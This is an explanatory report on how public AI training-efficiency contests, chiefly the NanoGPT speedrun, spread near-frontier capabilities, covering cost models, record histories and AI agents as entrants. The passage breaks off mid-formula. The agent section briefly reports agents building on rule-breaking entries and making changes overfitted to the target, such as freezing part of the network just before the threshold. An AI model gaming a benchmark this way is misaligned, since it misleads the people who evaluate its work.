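# How public training-efficiency races speed up the diffusion of near-frontier AI capabilities

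## Why capabilities spread as training gets cheaper

A training-efficiency race is a public contest to train an AI model to a fixed quality with less time, computing power or data, or to get the best model out of a fixed budget. In the NanoGPT speedrun, for example, each entry has to reach the same target faster than the last record, and every winning recipe goes online for anyone to reuse. The models in these contests are far smaller than the ones behind commercial chatbots, but a technique that saves computing power on a small model may also save it on a large one.

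A few companies with very large budgets build the frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. Near-frontier capabilities are those that frontier models first had some months or a few years ago, and other developers keep reproducing them at a fraction of the original cost. Most of this spread is ordinary and useful, but it is less welcome when the capability is, for example, finding and exploiting security holes in software.

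### What goes into a language model

A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or word fragment) that could come next. Its behaviour depends on its weights, often many billions of numbers that training adjusts gradually to improve its predictions. Developers start with pre-training on an enormous collection of text, then refine the model in post-training with worked examples and rewards for good answers. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

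The money buys compute (time on those chips), data and skilled labour. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) breaks down the development cost of four models from 2020 to 2023, including GPT-4. Computing hardware made up 47–64% of the cost, research staff (including their equity) 29–49%, and energy only 2–6%. The paper also estimates that a whole project, including experiments and failed attempts, uses 1.2 to 4 times the compute of the final training run. A published recipe can save on both staff and experimental compute, because somebody else has already paid the engineers and run the failed experiments.

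Researchers measure training compute in FLOPs. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, and the count is a total for the training run, not a speed. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, assume that a dollar buys about 10^17 FLOPs, so a $1,000 training run uses about 10^20.

The standard measure of how badly a trained model predicts text is its loss. This is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gives to each token that actually comes next in text it has not seen. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69, and one that always gives it a probability of one tenth has a loss of 2.30, so lower is better. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A loss of 2.30 is therefore a perplexity of 10, about as much uncertainty as a choice among ten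 equally likely tokens. Pachocki (2026), chief scientist at OpenAI, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that AI companies should use perplexity as the common yardstick for comparing their progress. Loss also suits races, because a fixed loss makes a clear finish line.

Loss falls predictably as compute grows, but slowly. Gundlach and colleagues use the relation

L = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

where C is training compute in FLOPs and 1.7 is a floor that no amount of compute gets under. To halve the part of the loss above the floor, a developer needs nearly 90 times the compute. This is why the best models cost so much, and also why a method that gets the same loss from half the compute is worth having.

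Copying a model's weights costs almost nothing once they exist, so the developer of a closed model keeps them on its own servers and lets customers use the model through an app or an API, an interface through which other software sends requests. The developer can filter or log those requests, or cut a customer off. It has no such control over an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download. Users can remove the safeguards with a little further training, and nobody can recall the copies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that open-weight is less open than open source, because developers often keep the training code and data to themselves. Entrants in a training-efficiency race, by contrast, publish their training methods, but the models they train are very small.

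### From dollars to performance

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, set out a simple model of how falling costs spread capabilities. It starts with a developer who spends i dollars on training compute. Hardware turns the dollars into a budget of b operations:

b = f_h(i)

Here f_h is hardware price-performance, or how many operations the money buys. Algorithms then turn the operations into a trained model with performance p:

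p = f_a(b)

The function f_a represents algorithmic efficiency, which is how good a model the best available methods can produce with a given number of operations. Composing it with f_h gives performance as a function of money, p = f_a(f_h(i)). Both functions rise from year to year as chips and methods improve, so the same i buys a higher p.

The paper defines performance as something directly measurable, such as loss (with the sign reversed so that higher is better), and a capability as something a model can do in the world, such as solving coding problems. Performance improves smoothly, but a capability may appear rather suddenly once performance passes some level.

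The yearly improvement shifts the whole curve of performance (p) against investment (i). A given level of performance becomes cheaper to reach, so more actors can afford it. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. Everyone, including the leaders, also gets a better model for the same money, which is the performance effect. Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe (2020) introduced both terms in *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency*, where they applied them to methods that need less data.

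The access effect can be very large. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. GPT-3, a language model OpenAI trained in 2020, needed at least $4.6 million of compute at cloud prices. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed the same performance for a tenth of that. Pilz and colleagues, who collected both examples, imagine three kinds of actor and a "Capability X" that a model gains when its performance crosses a threshold.

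At the start, nobody can afford to develop capability X. After the first round of improvements, a large investor can, because it spends heavily to push the frontier. Everyone else has better models than before, but these still fall short of X. The paper's real example is GPT-4, the first model trained with more than 10^25 FLOPs (a hundred thousand times the compute of the $1,000 run above), which showed mathematical and coding abilities that nobody had seen in a model before.

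A further fall in training costs brings in secondary actors, which spend substantial sums without trying to lead. They may be big companies that build AI into their products or small AI firms on limited budgets. They can rent hardware instead of buying a data centre. Cottier and colleagues estimate that the hardware behind GPT-4 cost $800 million to buy, but that the final training run cost only about $40 million in hardware depreciation and energy. Renting avoids the purchase price, though their cost estimates based on cloud prices are about twice as high as those based on ownership.

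Individuals, academic groups and volunteer collectives are the last to be able to achieve X. By then the large investor is well past X and may be the only one with some Capability Y.

Large investors get a capability first only because of their budgets, so this order holds only for capabilities that need a lot of compute. Pilz and colleagues note an exception in biology. AlphaFold, a model that predicts the shapes of proteins, took about 10^20 FLOPs to train, a thousandth of what GPT-3 took. Specialised tools of that size could matter for weapons, and they could be developed without a large investor ever having them.

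### How long a given fall in cost takes

The model has no dates in it, but a short formula supplies them. Let a be the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency and h the yearly gain in hardware per dollar, both as multipliers. If methods need a third of the compute after a year, a is 3. The cost of a fixed level of performance after t years is then its first cost divided by (a × h)^t, and the time until it has fallen K-fold is

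years = ln K / ln(a × h)

Gundlach and colleagues use the inverse of this relation, in which effective compute on a constant budget grows by a factor of a × h each year.

The table assumes a hundredfold fall (K = 100) and gives results for two rates of improvement in chip performance per dollar. At the first rate, performance per dollar doubles every two years, so h is the square root of 2, about 1.41. The second is the somewhat faster rate that Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in computing, measured for chips sold from 2023 to 2025, which was 49% a year, with a 90% interval from 36% to 66%.

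| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency (a) | Years to a hundredfold fall, h = 1.41 | Years, h = 1.49 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 5.6 | 5.3 |
| 3 | 3.2 | 3.1 |
| 6 | 2.2 | 2.1 |

The three values of a are illustrations that span a wide range, not measured rates for language models. Hardware makes little difference here. Without any progress in algorithms, better chips would take about 13 years to cut the cost a hundredfold.

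Suppose Capability X first costs $100 million, the secondary actor can spend $1 million, and the individual can spend $10,000. At a = 3, the secondary actor reaches X after 3.2 years and the individual after 6.4 years. At a = 6, they reach it after 2.2 and 4.3 years, respectively.

The formula also gives a rough estimate of how much races could matter. If public contests raised the yearly gain from 3 to 3.3, the wait for a hundredfold fall in cost would shrink by roughly ten weeks, from about 3.2 years to 3.0. A tenth more progress every year is a lot to expect from contests on tiny models. To move these dates by much, the races would have to supply a large part of all algorithmic progress, or bring it to people who would otherwise not get it.

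Cost here covers only compute. If staff make up 40% of the cost of a $100 million project, a hundredfold fall in the price of compute still leaves a bill of more than $40 million. Staff have to find the data, get thousands of chips to work together and notice when a run goes wrong. That work also gets cheaper through published code, shared experience and hired staff, but a and h don't include those savings.

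### Three assumptions, relaxed

Pilz and colleagues build the basic model on three assumptions, and then drop them one by one.

They first hold every actor's budget constant. In reality, the leaders' budgets have grown sharply. GPT-3 cost about $4.6 million to train, and GPT-4, three years later, reportedly cost up to $100 million. The trend has continued. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard, last updated in November 2026, the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and the cost of training has grown 3.5-fold a year. Rising budgets let the leaders reach X sooner and go further beyond it, but they don't slow the fall in the price of X for everyone else. The leaders can therefore extend their lead while X keeps spreading.

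The assumption that matters most for the races is that developers have equal access to improvements. Large developers hire many of the best researchers, tend to find new methods first, and have grown reluctant to publish them. OpenAI described the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but disclosed almost nothing about these for GPT-4 in 2023. Pilz and colleagues expect unpublished methods to spread mainly through leaks, staff who change employers, and outsiders who discover them independently. Some leading developers also design their own chips and get them earlier and cheaper than their customers do.

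The leaders therefore have a different *a* from everyone else, and the dates in the table depend on everyone else's rate. The two rates may have diverged recently. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) compares 13 OpenAI models on the same unseen code and finds that loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Both more compute and better methods can lower loss, but outsiders don't share in any gains that come from unpublished methods. Public races help narrow the gap because everyone gets their findings at the same time.

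The last assumption, that actors have only the capabilities of models they train themselves, is false, as the authors say. Anyone with a credit card can use a frontier model through an API, under the developer's rules. Some large developers publish their weights, as Meta did with Llama 2 in 2023, and can then no longer enforce those rules. A competitor or a state might also steal the weights of a closed model. In each of these cases an actor gets X before it can afford to train the model itself, so the formula's dates are best read as the latest dates by which actors will have X.

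### Why the leaders can stay ahead

The performance effect means that leading firms can keep their advantage even when everyone can train better models. A method that lets a small firm match yesterday's best model also lets the largest firm train a better model than it had. As long as more performance is worth having, the firm with the most compute keeps a lead, and when an improvement first unlocks a new capability, that firm may be the only one to have it for a while. Tucker and colleagues add that a large firm often earns more from the same improvement, since a 5% rise in user engagement is worth more to a company with a billion users than to one with a thousand.

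The lead does shrink where performance reaches a ceiling. Classifiers for handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, which left almost no room for improvement. A ceiling can also be practical. For example, a voice-controlled device that only has to recognise a fixed set of commands gains nothing from handling rare words better. Near a ceiling, the performance effect fades for the leaders while the access effect continues, so the followers catch up.

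Gundlach and colleagues think diminishing returns have much the same effect even without a hard ceiling. They compare a developer whose spending grows about 3.6-fold a year with one whose budget stays at $1,000, and assume both have the same chips and algorithms. Each further doubling of compute reduces the loss by less than the one before, so the gap in loss between their models widens, peaks and then closes. With their main parameters, the peak comes a little over three years after $1,000 was last enough to train a leading model. With an older, flatter scaling law, it takes about ten years. Their evidence from real models is mixed. Among models with similar prices per token, the best came very close to the overall leaders. When they sorted models by size, as a rough proxy for training compute, the gap looked constant or even growing. They also doubt that the argument holds for models that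 learn from their own trial and error as well as from human text.

Whether a follower catches up with the leader depends on what is measured. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) shows that the follower must eventually catch up on any measure with an upper bound, such as a test score out of 100, even if the leader's compute grows exponentially faster. On a measure without a bound, the follower generally catches up only if the measure grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, which is very slow.

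The same two models can fit both patterns, because the gap between them can narrow on one measure and widen on another. Suppose a task has many steps and one mistake ruins it. A leader that errs on 1% of steps has an even chance of finishing a 69-step task, while a follower that errs on 2% has an even chance at 34 steps. If both cut their error rates tenfold, their success rates per step rise to 99.9% and 99.8%, a difference hardly anyone would notice. But the leader now has an even chance at 693 steps and the follower at 346, so the gap in task length has grown from 35 steps to 347.

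Fogelson and colleagues argue that for some dangerous capabilities, the relevant measure may be a threshold. If a model can reliably guide a novice through the hard part of making a weapon, most of the harm is already possible, even if a better model exists elsewhere. Similarly, a cheap phone now beats any world chess champion, and the existence of stronger engines makes no difference to the champion. Other harms do depend on relative strength. Someone attacking a computer network, for example, faces defenders who may have a better model. Fogelson and colleagues also warn that even if capabilities converge in the long run, the leaders may well pull further ahead over the next few years, and that secret methods would prolong that period.

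### The routes a capability takes

Even as training gets cheaper, training a model from scratch is a slower way to acquire a capability than the alternatives. The faster routes differ mostly in how much work the recipient has to do.

Published methods leave the most work to the reader. A paper, code repository or race record raises the training efficiency available to everyone, but the reader still needs chips, data and people. In an open reproduction, an outside group rebuilds a known model or method and publishes a working recipe, including the details that the first developer left out. This saves the next group much of the trial and error, which cheaper compute doesn't reduce.

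In distillation, a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Distillation alone can't advance the frontier, because the stronger model has to exist already, but it can transfer capabilities from closed models. Researchers have done it with as few as 1,000 examples, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

Anyone who obtains a model's released weights pays nothing to train it and only has to pay to run it. The same is true of someone who steals weights that a developer meant to keep private. Theft becomes harder to rule out as training gets cheaper, because more organisations then have a model with any given capability, and a thief only needs to steal from the one with the weakest security. As of December 2025, there was no confirmed public case of anyone stealing a model's weights.

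## How public training races work and what they have produced

The NanoGPT speedrun is based on GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. By late May 2024, llm.c, a compact training program by OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy, could reproduce the smallest GPT-2 in 45 minutes on eight Nvidia H100 chips. Keller Jordan, a machine-learning researcher, began cutting that time and invited others to beat him. The contest is named after NanoGPT, an older Karpathy program that the code descends from.

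### The rules of the speedrun

Jordan, Bernstein, Rappazzo and colleagues (2024) set out the task in *Modded-NanoGPT*, the contest's public code repository. An entry must use eight H100 GPUs to train a neural network to a loss of 3.28 or less on FineWeb, a public collection of web text. The loss is measured on 10.5 million tokens of test text, and 3.28 corresponds to a perplexity of about 27. Jordan and colleagues chose this target because Karpathy's copy of GPT-2 had reached it.

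Entrants can change almost anything, including the network's design, the learning rule and the code. They can't alter the stream of text or turn on certain compiler settings that save a few seconds of training but can take over half an hour of preparation. Models are also limited to roughly 124 million active parameters per token, the size of the smallest GPT-2, according to Gundlach's *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*. Only active parameters count, so an entrant can add a large lookup table if each token uses just a few of its rows.

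A contributor copies the current record's code, changes it and submits the new code and training logs in a pull request, a public proposal to merge them into the repository. Training is partly random, so the same code gives a slightly different loss each time, and the contributor must include enough runs to show that the average loss is at or below 3.28 with a p-value under 0.01. Once a maintainer accepts the entry, its code becomes the next contributor's starting point. Anyone with eight H100s can rerun it with a few commands.

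The margins are thin enough that mistakes can go unnoticed. Entries that only make the code run faster, without changing how the model learns, don't need the statistical test. In 2025 the holder of record 24 ran the test anyway and found that records 23 and 24, and very probably 22 and 25, averaged 3.281, narrowly missing the target. Jordan thought the most likely cause was a change he had made to how one layer rounds its numbers, and he let the records stand.

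Participants spend most of their effort on ideas that fail. *modded nanoGPT WR* (djdumpling, 2026) describes how three Yale students brought the record down to 81.2 seconds in May 2026 as part of a course. They tried about two dozen ideas from recent papers, chatbot sessions and the leaderboard of another race. They rejected about a third after a single run. They tested the rest about eight times each, because the loss varies by about 0.0014 from run to run, which hides small effects. Several newer optimizers failed because they need more than 1,500 steps to warm up, which is longer than the whole run. Other changes made each step faster but triggered recompilation, which took more time than they saved.

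Exclusive Self-Attention, or XSA, was the idea that worked. When a model combines a token with its context, part of the result repeats information about the token that the model already carries forward, and XSA subtracts this repetition. Subtracting all of it in three layers left the loss at 3.2816, slightly too high to pass. The students then had the model learn how much to subtract for each of 36 attention heads, the units that combine tokens with their context. That lowered the loss enough to drop 30 of the 1,440 scheduled training steps and still pass. The students changed about 15 lines of code and saved 0.6 seconds.

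The choice of machine affects the time about as much as an entry like this does. A record of about 81.8 seconds took 85.9 seconds when the students ran it on rented H100s, so only times from the same setup are comparable.

### From 45 minutes to 77.5 seconds

| Date | Time | Change |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 45 minutes | Karpathy's baseline |
| October 2024 | 24.9 minutes | Muon optimizer |
| November 2024 | 5.03 minutes | FlexAttention |
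| January 2025 | 2.99 minutes | Several changes to attention and the optimizer |
| October 2025 | 2.35 minutes | A refined version of Muon |
| March 2026 | 1.43 minutes (86 seconds) | 77th record |
| May 2026 | 81.2 seconds | XSA |
| June 2026 | 77.5 seconds | An automated research system |

The record time fell steeply until January 2025, then stayed near three minutes for half a year. Contributors cut it by another 20% between July and October 2025 and continued to lower it after that. By March 2026, 36 people had set 77 records, according to a count by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. Recursive's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (2026) reports a June 2026 time of 77.5 seconds, against a previous best of 79.7 seconds. Training at that speed is about 35 times as fast as Karpathy's baseline.

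This took surprisingly little money. In a later analysis of 82 records, METR (2026) estimated the human effort at about 1,650 hours, worth $250,000 at $150 an hour. Ten of the 38 contributors accounted for 90% of the speedup. Two of the most prolific had each spent only $3,000–4,000 on computing time across all their records, and one said the bottleneck was ideas. The estimate of hours is rough because an AI model judged the effort behind each entry from the code, and METR then scaled the total up by 58% to match what the two contributors remembered about six of their records. The estimate also leaves out the research that produced the ideas.

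### Four changes that saved time

At each training step, the program runs some text through the model, calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the loss (the gradient), and adjusts the weights accordingly. The optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into adjustments, and Muon is a new optimizer.

Most of a language model's weights sit in large matrices, and the gradient for each matrix is a matrix of the same shape. Any such matrix is a sum of separate patterns, each with its own strength. A few strong patterns tend to dominate, so a plain update mostly moves the weights along those few and barely learns from the rest. Muon takes a running average of recent gradients, keeps its patterns and makes their strengths roughly equal. In symbols, if the averaged gradient is

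G = U S Vᵀ

where the diagonal matrix S holds the strengths, Muon adjusts the weights by approximately U Vᵀ.

Computing U, S and V exactly at every step would take far too long. Muon instead scales G so that no strength exceeds 1, calls the result X, and five times over replaces X with

aX + b(XXᵀ)X + c(XXᵀ)²X, with a = 3.4445, b = −4.7750 and c = 2.0315

This needs only matrix multiplication, which the chips do very fast. Each round turns a strength s into a·s + b·s³ + c·s⁵ and leaves the patterns unchanged. After five rounds, a strength of 0.1 becomes 0.71 and a strength of 0.01 becomes 0.70, so a tenfold difference nearly disappears. The strengths don't settle at exactly 1, but Jordan and colleagues found that this hardly matters. They report that Muon uses training text about 1.5 times as efficiently as Adam, the usual optimizer, and adds less than 2% to the running time. Muon cut the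 record from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes, and the developers of some very large models, including Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, later adopted it.

FlexAttention saved more time in a single record. Attention is the part of the model in which each token draws on earlier ones. Comparing every token in a text of n tokens with every earlier token takes about n²/2 comparisons, so doubling the length quadruples the work. Up to November 2024, the speedrun cut its text into pieces of 1,024 tokens and compared all the pairs within each piece. FlexAttention, then a new feature of PyTorch, the software library that most AI researchers use, lets a programmer state which pairs to compare, and the chip skips the rest. A string of 65,536 tokens contains about 2.1 billion pairs, but only about 67 million if each token is compared with at most the 1,024 tokens before it. Record 12 used FlexAttention to train on strings of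 65,536 tokens and cut the time from 7.2 to 5.03 minutes. The next record saved another 22 seconds by comparing each token with fewer earlier tokens at the start of training and increasing the number as training went on.

Lower precision means storing numbers in fewer bits. Programs of this kind normally use 32-bit numbers, but chips can move and multiply 16-bit and 8-bit numbers faster, and a network tolerates the rounding errors in many places. Record 10 moved the signals between layers to 16 bits and cut the time from 8.2 to 7.8 minutes. Record 19 used 8 bits in the last layer, which scores each of about 50,000 possible next tokens. Together with two other changes, this cut the time from 3.4 to 3.14 minutes. According to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, a 2025 essay by a leading contributor, the main weight matrices stayed at 32 bits because the loss is more sensitive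 to rounding there.

Later, in January 2026, ClassicLarry (2026), in *New Record*, added a lookup table with entries for pairs of neighbouring tokens. A model normally uses some of its layers to work out that "York" means something different after "New", and the table gives it a shortcut. Since 50,000 tokens make 2.5 billion possible pairs, a formula assigns each pair to a slot in a much smaller table, so some pairs share a slot. Together with two minor fixes, this cut the run from 1,765 steps to 1,600 and saved 5.6 seconds, a large gain in a contest where records often improve by less than a second.

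Gundlach estimates that nearly all the speedup comes from doing fewer operations, and that getting more operations per second out of the chips contributed only a factor of about 1.1 from 2024 to 2026. AI models worked out the operation counts behind this figure. Karpathy's baseline code was also already efficient, so it left less room to increase operations per second than an ordinary program would.

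### Where the ideas came from

In its April 2026 analysis, METR sorted the 77 records by the origin of their main idea. Imported ideas are known techniques taken directly from a paper or a library, adapted ideas are substantially changed versions of existing techniques, and invented ideas originated in the speedrun. Imported ideas made training 6.7 times faster, adapted ideas 3.0 times and invented ideas 1.6 times. Apart from rounding, these factors multiply to the total speedup of 31. On a logarithmic scale, imported ideas account for a little over half of the progress, adapted ideas for about a third and invented ideas for about a seventh.

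The same analysis graded each idea as shallow, moderate, deep or breakthrough, depending on how non-obvious it was. Shallow and moderate ideas gave a factor of about 21, leaving only about 1.5 for all the deeper ideas, including Muon. FlexAttention is sophisticated software, but the speedrun contributor only had to switch to it.

One METR researcher did the sorting with help from an AI coding tool, and some of the classifications are debatable. Muon counts as invented, but Jordan and colleagues had worked out many of its details in an earlier race to train image classifiers, and its fast method for evening out the strengths came from a draft paper by Jeremy Bernstein and Laker Newhouse. A stricter judge might classify Muon as adapted, which would leave even less credited to pure invention.

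Only one of the first 20 records was an invention, compared with a third of those since. Contributors seem to have first worked through a backlog of published methods and then had to think of their own. In its later analysis, METR estimates that an invented idea takes about eight times as much effort per 1% of speedup as an imported one. Before about record 19, a 1% speedup cost around $200 of labour. Since then it has cost around $2,500, with no clear upward trend.

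The speedrun has mostly collected methods that were already public and tested which of them work together. This testing is valuable because, as the Yale students found, few of the improvements announced in papers still help when added to a well-tuned program. A small developer who starts from the current record gets working code for dozens of methods, already adjusted to one another. But the published records contain only successes, so the next person may well repeat the failures. The tests also favour methods that help within 1,500 steps, so entrants discard those that need a longer run, even if they would help a larger model.

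A leading laboratory has less to gain, because it can read the same papers and has the staff to test them. The contributor who wrote the 2025 essay, and who set many of that year's records, doesn't work in AI and had been studying language models in his spare time for six months. When a reader objected that publishing such work speeds up AI development, he replied that most of his changes were "pretty surface level" and that he expected the laboratories to be well ahead. Another reader answered that AI is a wide and shallow field in which an amateur might still find something new. Muon supports that reader's point, but the speedrun's other results fit the contributor's view better. If he is right, the speedrun contributes mainly to the access effect, because it gives outsiders techniques whose equivalents the leading laboratories probably have.

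### What GPT-2 costs now

The speedrun uses the smallest GPT-2, but training costs for the largest, which has about 1.5 billion parameters, can be traced back to the original. In 2019 OpenAI trained it for a week on 32 of Google's TPU v3 chips at $8 an hour each, or about $43,000 in total. Karpathy's 2024 replication cost $672. In January 2026 he replicated it again for about $73, in 3.04 hours on eight H100s, using nanochat, his program for building a small chatbot from scratch. Willison (2026) quotes Karpathy's summary that the cost fell 600-fold in seven years, or about 2.5-fold a year.

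Gundlach breaks down the first part of this fall, from 2019 to 2024. Chips in 2024 gave about ten times as many operations per dollar. Karpathy's run also needed about a third of the operations, because it used better text and did not repeat it many times. Gundlach attributes the remaining factor of a little over two to keeping the chips busier. He warns that the prices and the details of OpenAI's run are uncertain, so this last gain could be much larger or close to nothing.

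The drop from $672 to $73 came on the same type of chip, so hardware explains little of it. The race's contribution is also clearest here. Karpathy wrote that many of the latest improvements in nanochat originated in the speedrun. Jordan and his colleagues had already shown in October 2024 that a scaled-up version of their code could match the largest GPT-2 for $233, when they estimated that Karpathy's own method cost $576. The race can't be credited with the whole ninefold drop, though, because the test changed. The 2024 replications aimed for GPT-2's score on a single test of everyday reasoning, while nanochat has to beat GPT-2's score on CORE, an average over 22 tests.

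Nanochat now has its own race. Under the rules in its *Leaderboard* document, entrants compete to beat GPT-2's CORE score in the shortest time on eight H100s. Unlike the speedrun, this race lets them change the training text. Within days of the first entry, the record fell from 3.04 to 2.91 hours, a run that costs about $70.

The speedrun's pace is a poor guide to the field's, because Karpathy's baseline left out many methods that other researchers had already published, and much of the early progress came from adding them. The 31-fold speedup in 22 months works out to more than sixfold a year, which would fall in the fastest row of the earlier table on falling costs. Gundlach estimates that algorithmic efficiency at this scale improved about 1.6-fold a year between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.2-fold if better use of data is included. The 1.6-fold rate matches the slowest row of that table.

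### Contests with other rules

Training contests are older than the speedrun. DAWNBench, which Stanford researchers launched in 2017, ranked entries by the time and money they needed to train an image classifier to 93% accuracy. MLPerf followed in 2018 with the backing of chip makers and technology companies. Its main division fixes the model, so the results mostly compare hardware and the software that runs it. AlgoPerf, which published its first competition results in 2024, fixes the hardware and compares training algorithms on several different tasks. This makes it harder to win by tuning to a single target, as speedrun contributors can.

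OpenAI's Parameter Golf ran for eight weeks in the spring of 2026. Participants competed for the lowest loss on FineWeb. The weights and training code together had to fit into 16 megabytes, and training could take no more than ten minutes on eight H100s. OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us* reports more than 2,000 submissions from over 1,000 participants, many of whom used free computing time from a $1 million sponsorship. To set a record, an entry had to lower the loss by at least 0.005, according to the guide *Record submissions*. CodeSOTA's *Parameter Golf* page lists 48 accepted records.

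Sixteen megabytes hold 8 million weights at 16 bits each but 32 million at 4 bits, so many entrants worked on quantization, which means rounding the weights to fewer bits with as little damage to the model as possible. The rules also allowed ten minutes for evaluation on top of the training time, and some entrants used it to keep training the model during the test, but only on passages that had already been scored. These techniques are more useful for fitting a model on a phone than for training a large one cheaply. OpenAI ran the contest partly to find people to hire.

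Ideas move quickly from one race to another. XSA appeared in a research paper, then in Parameter Golf, and soon afterwards in the Yale students' speedrun entry. Ideas also moved from the speedrun to Parameter Golf. OpenAI praises one Parameter Golf entry for introducing a blend of each token with the previous one and a table for pairs of neighbouring tokens, but the speedrun had adopted very similar mechanisms in September 2025 and January 2026.

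*NanoGPT Slowrun*, which started in February 2026, reverses the speedrun's main rule by giving every entrant the same 100 million tokens and awarding the win to the lowest loss. One track allows an hour on eight H100s, another 15 minutes, and a third has almost no limit (up to a week on 64 H100s). Its organisers acknowledge that the speedrun has also made training more data-efficient, since training on less text is one way to finish sooner, but they think a race against the clock rules out slow methods that learn more from each token.

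The baseline model has 2.7 billion parameters, 27 for every token of training text, and it works only because of unusually strong regularisation, which stops a model from memorising its data. Without that, a model half the size did better. In the unlimited track, contributors trained eight such models and averaged their predictions, which lowered the loss from 3.402 to 3.264 in a day. By 7 March they had reached 3.126 with a 16-hour run in which each model learned from the one before it as well as from the text. These methods don't make training cheaper. They suit developers who have plenty of chips but are running out of good text, so they may well help the leaders more than anyone trying to catch up.

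The speedrun format also works outside language modeling. *Speedrunning Tabular Foundation Model Pretraining* applies it to models that make predictions from tables of data. Contributors cut training time on a single chip from 74 minutes to 55 seconds, a factor of 81. As with the language speedrun, this speedup may partly reflect a slow baseline.

### AI agents as entrants

Between September 2025 and early 2026, four speedrun records credited an AI agent alongside a human. All four agents (Hiverge, Locus, Aster and Station) were specialised research systems. METR rated none of their ideas as deep, but noted that recent human entries looked much the same. Station did find that the compiled program was silently ignoring a setting for the attention window, a bug that people had missed for months. It is unknown how much the humans steered these systems or how many failed attempts came first.

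Prime Intellect, a company that rents out computing power and trains its own models, published a much fuller account in *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026). For two weeks, two coding agents, Codex running GPT-5.5 and Claude Code running Opus 4.7, worked on a separate speedrun track that counts training steps instead of seconds and lets entrants change only the optimizer and a few related settings. The agents made about 10,000 training runs and used about 14,000 chip-hours, which would cost more than $40,000 at $3 an hour, the rate implied by Karpathy's $73 run. Their best result was 2,930 steps, against a human record of 2,990.

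That is an improvement of 2%, and the agents relied heavily on other people's work to get it. They were good at tuning settings and combining known methods, but neither agent improved on the baseline when Prime Intellect required every idea to be new. One important part of the winning entry came from a human contributor's pull request, which Claude found only because the staff had restarted Claude after it stopped working. The staff stepped in about 100 times, mostly to see what the agents were doing.

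In August, Prime Intellect tried again with 18 models and no internet access, as described in *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*. The agents started at 3,290 steps, and by then a human contributor had claimed 2,600. Claude Fable 5 did best, reaching 2,726 steps after almost nine days, which closed 82% of the gap. GPT-5.5, one of the two models from the spring, reached only 3,234. Almost all the models came up with similar ideas, but the stronger ones did better because they ran more careful experiments, for example by repeating borderline tests and retrying rejected ideas after the rest of the recipe had changed. None of the 153 runs produced a fundamentally new method. Since the models could not look anything up, the winning techniques must have come from their own reasoning or their training, which may have included public records of earlier races.

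On the main track, METR gave six models budgets of up to $10,000 each, including computing time, and started them from record 78. Opus 4.8 found a speedup of about 1.5% and GPT-5.5 about 1%. The apparent gains of two older models, GPT-5 and Opus 4.1, were noise. At the human rate of $2,500 per 1%, Opus 4.8's gain would have cost less than $4,000. METR thinks its setup wasted a lot of computing time, but doubts that a more efficient one would have found much more. The speedrun's maintainer would have accepted about 70% of the agents' ideas, but described them as "mostly fiddling with knobs" and less useful for other models. He would have rejected two of the ten main changes because they were too closely fitted to the exact target. One of them froze part of the network just before the loss reached 3.28.

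Recursive's system did rather better in June, cutting 2.2 seconds, or 2.8%, from a record of 79.7 seconds. It runs many lines of research at once and checks that each apparent gain isn't due to chance or cheating before building on it. A few good human entries add up to about the same improvement, and Recursive didn't disclose the search's cost in its announcement. Agents had become useful competitors by mid-2026, but most of what they added came from carefully recombining existing techniques, as most of the human records had.

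The vast majority of entrants in Parameter Golf mentioned using an agent. OpenAI credits agents with making it easier to take part, because people could set up experiments and understand unfamiliar code much faster. Many submissions were small changes to whatever then led the leaderboard, so good ideas spread quickly. One entry combined the gains from at least two earlier ones, then got a deeper model to work on top of them. But agents also sometimes copied and built on entries that broke the rules and scored unusually well. On some days hundreds of submissions came in, more than the staff could read, so OpenAI built a Codex-based bot to flag the ones that needed human review.

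## Which race results carry over to large models

A speedrun entry trains about 124 million active parameters. Kimi K2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2025, uses 32 billion for each token, about 260 times as many, and took millions of times as much compute to train. A method that saves time on the small model may not help the large one or may make its training unstable. Muon, the optimizer behind the speedrun's third record, is the best-documented race result to carry over to large models, and it needed several fixes to work at that scale.

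### Muon from the speedrun to Kimi K2

In *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training* (2025), Liu, Su and colleagues at Moonshot report that Muon's advantage over AdamW, the usual version of Adam, shrank with larger models and more text. They found two problems that don't show up in a short run on a small model.

One problem with Muon was that some weights kept growing until 16-bit numbers could no longer represent them precisely. The remedy was weight decay, a standard technique that shrinks every weight slightly at each step. In a test with 800 million parameters and 100 billion tokens, plain Muon started faster than AdamW, but Muon with weight decay reached a lower loss than both.

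The other problem was the size of the updates. In a matrix with A rows and B columns, Muon's typical change to a single weight, before the learning rate comes in, is

√(1 / max(A, B))

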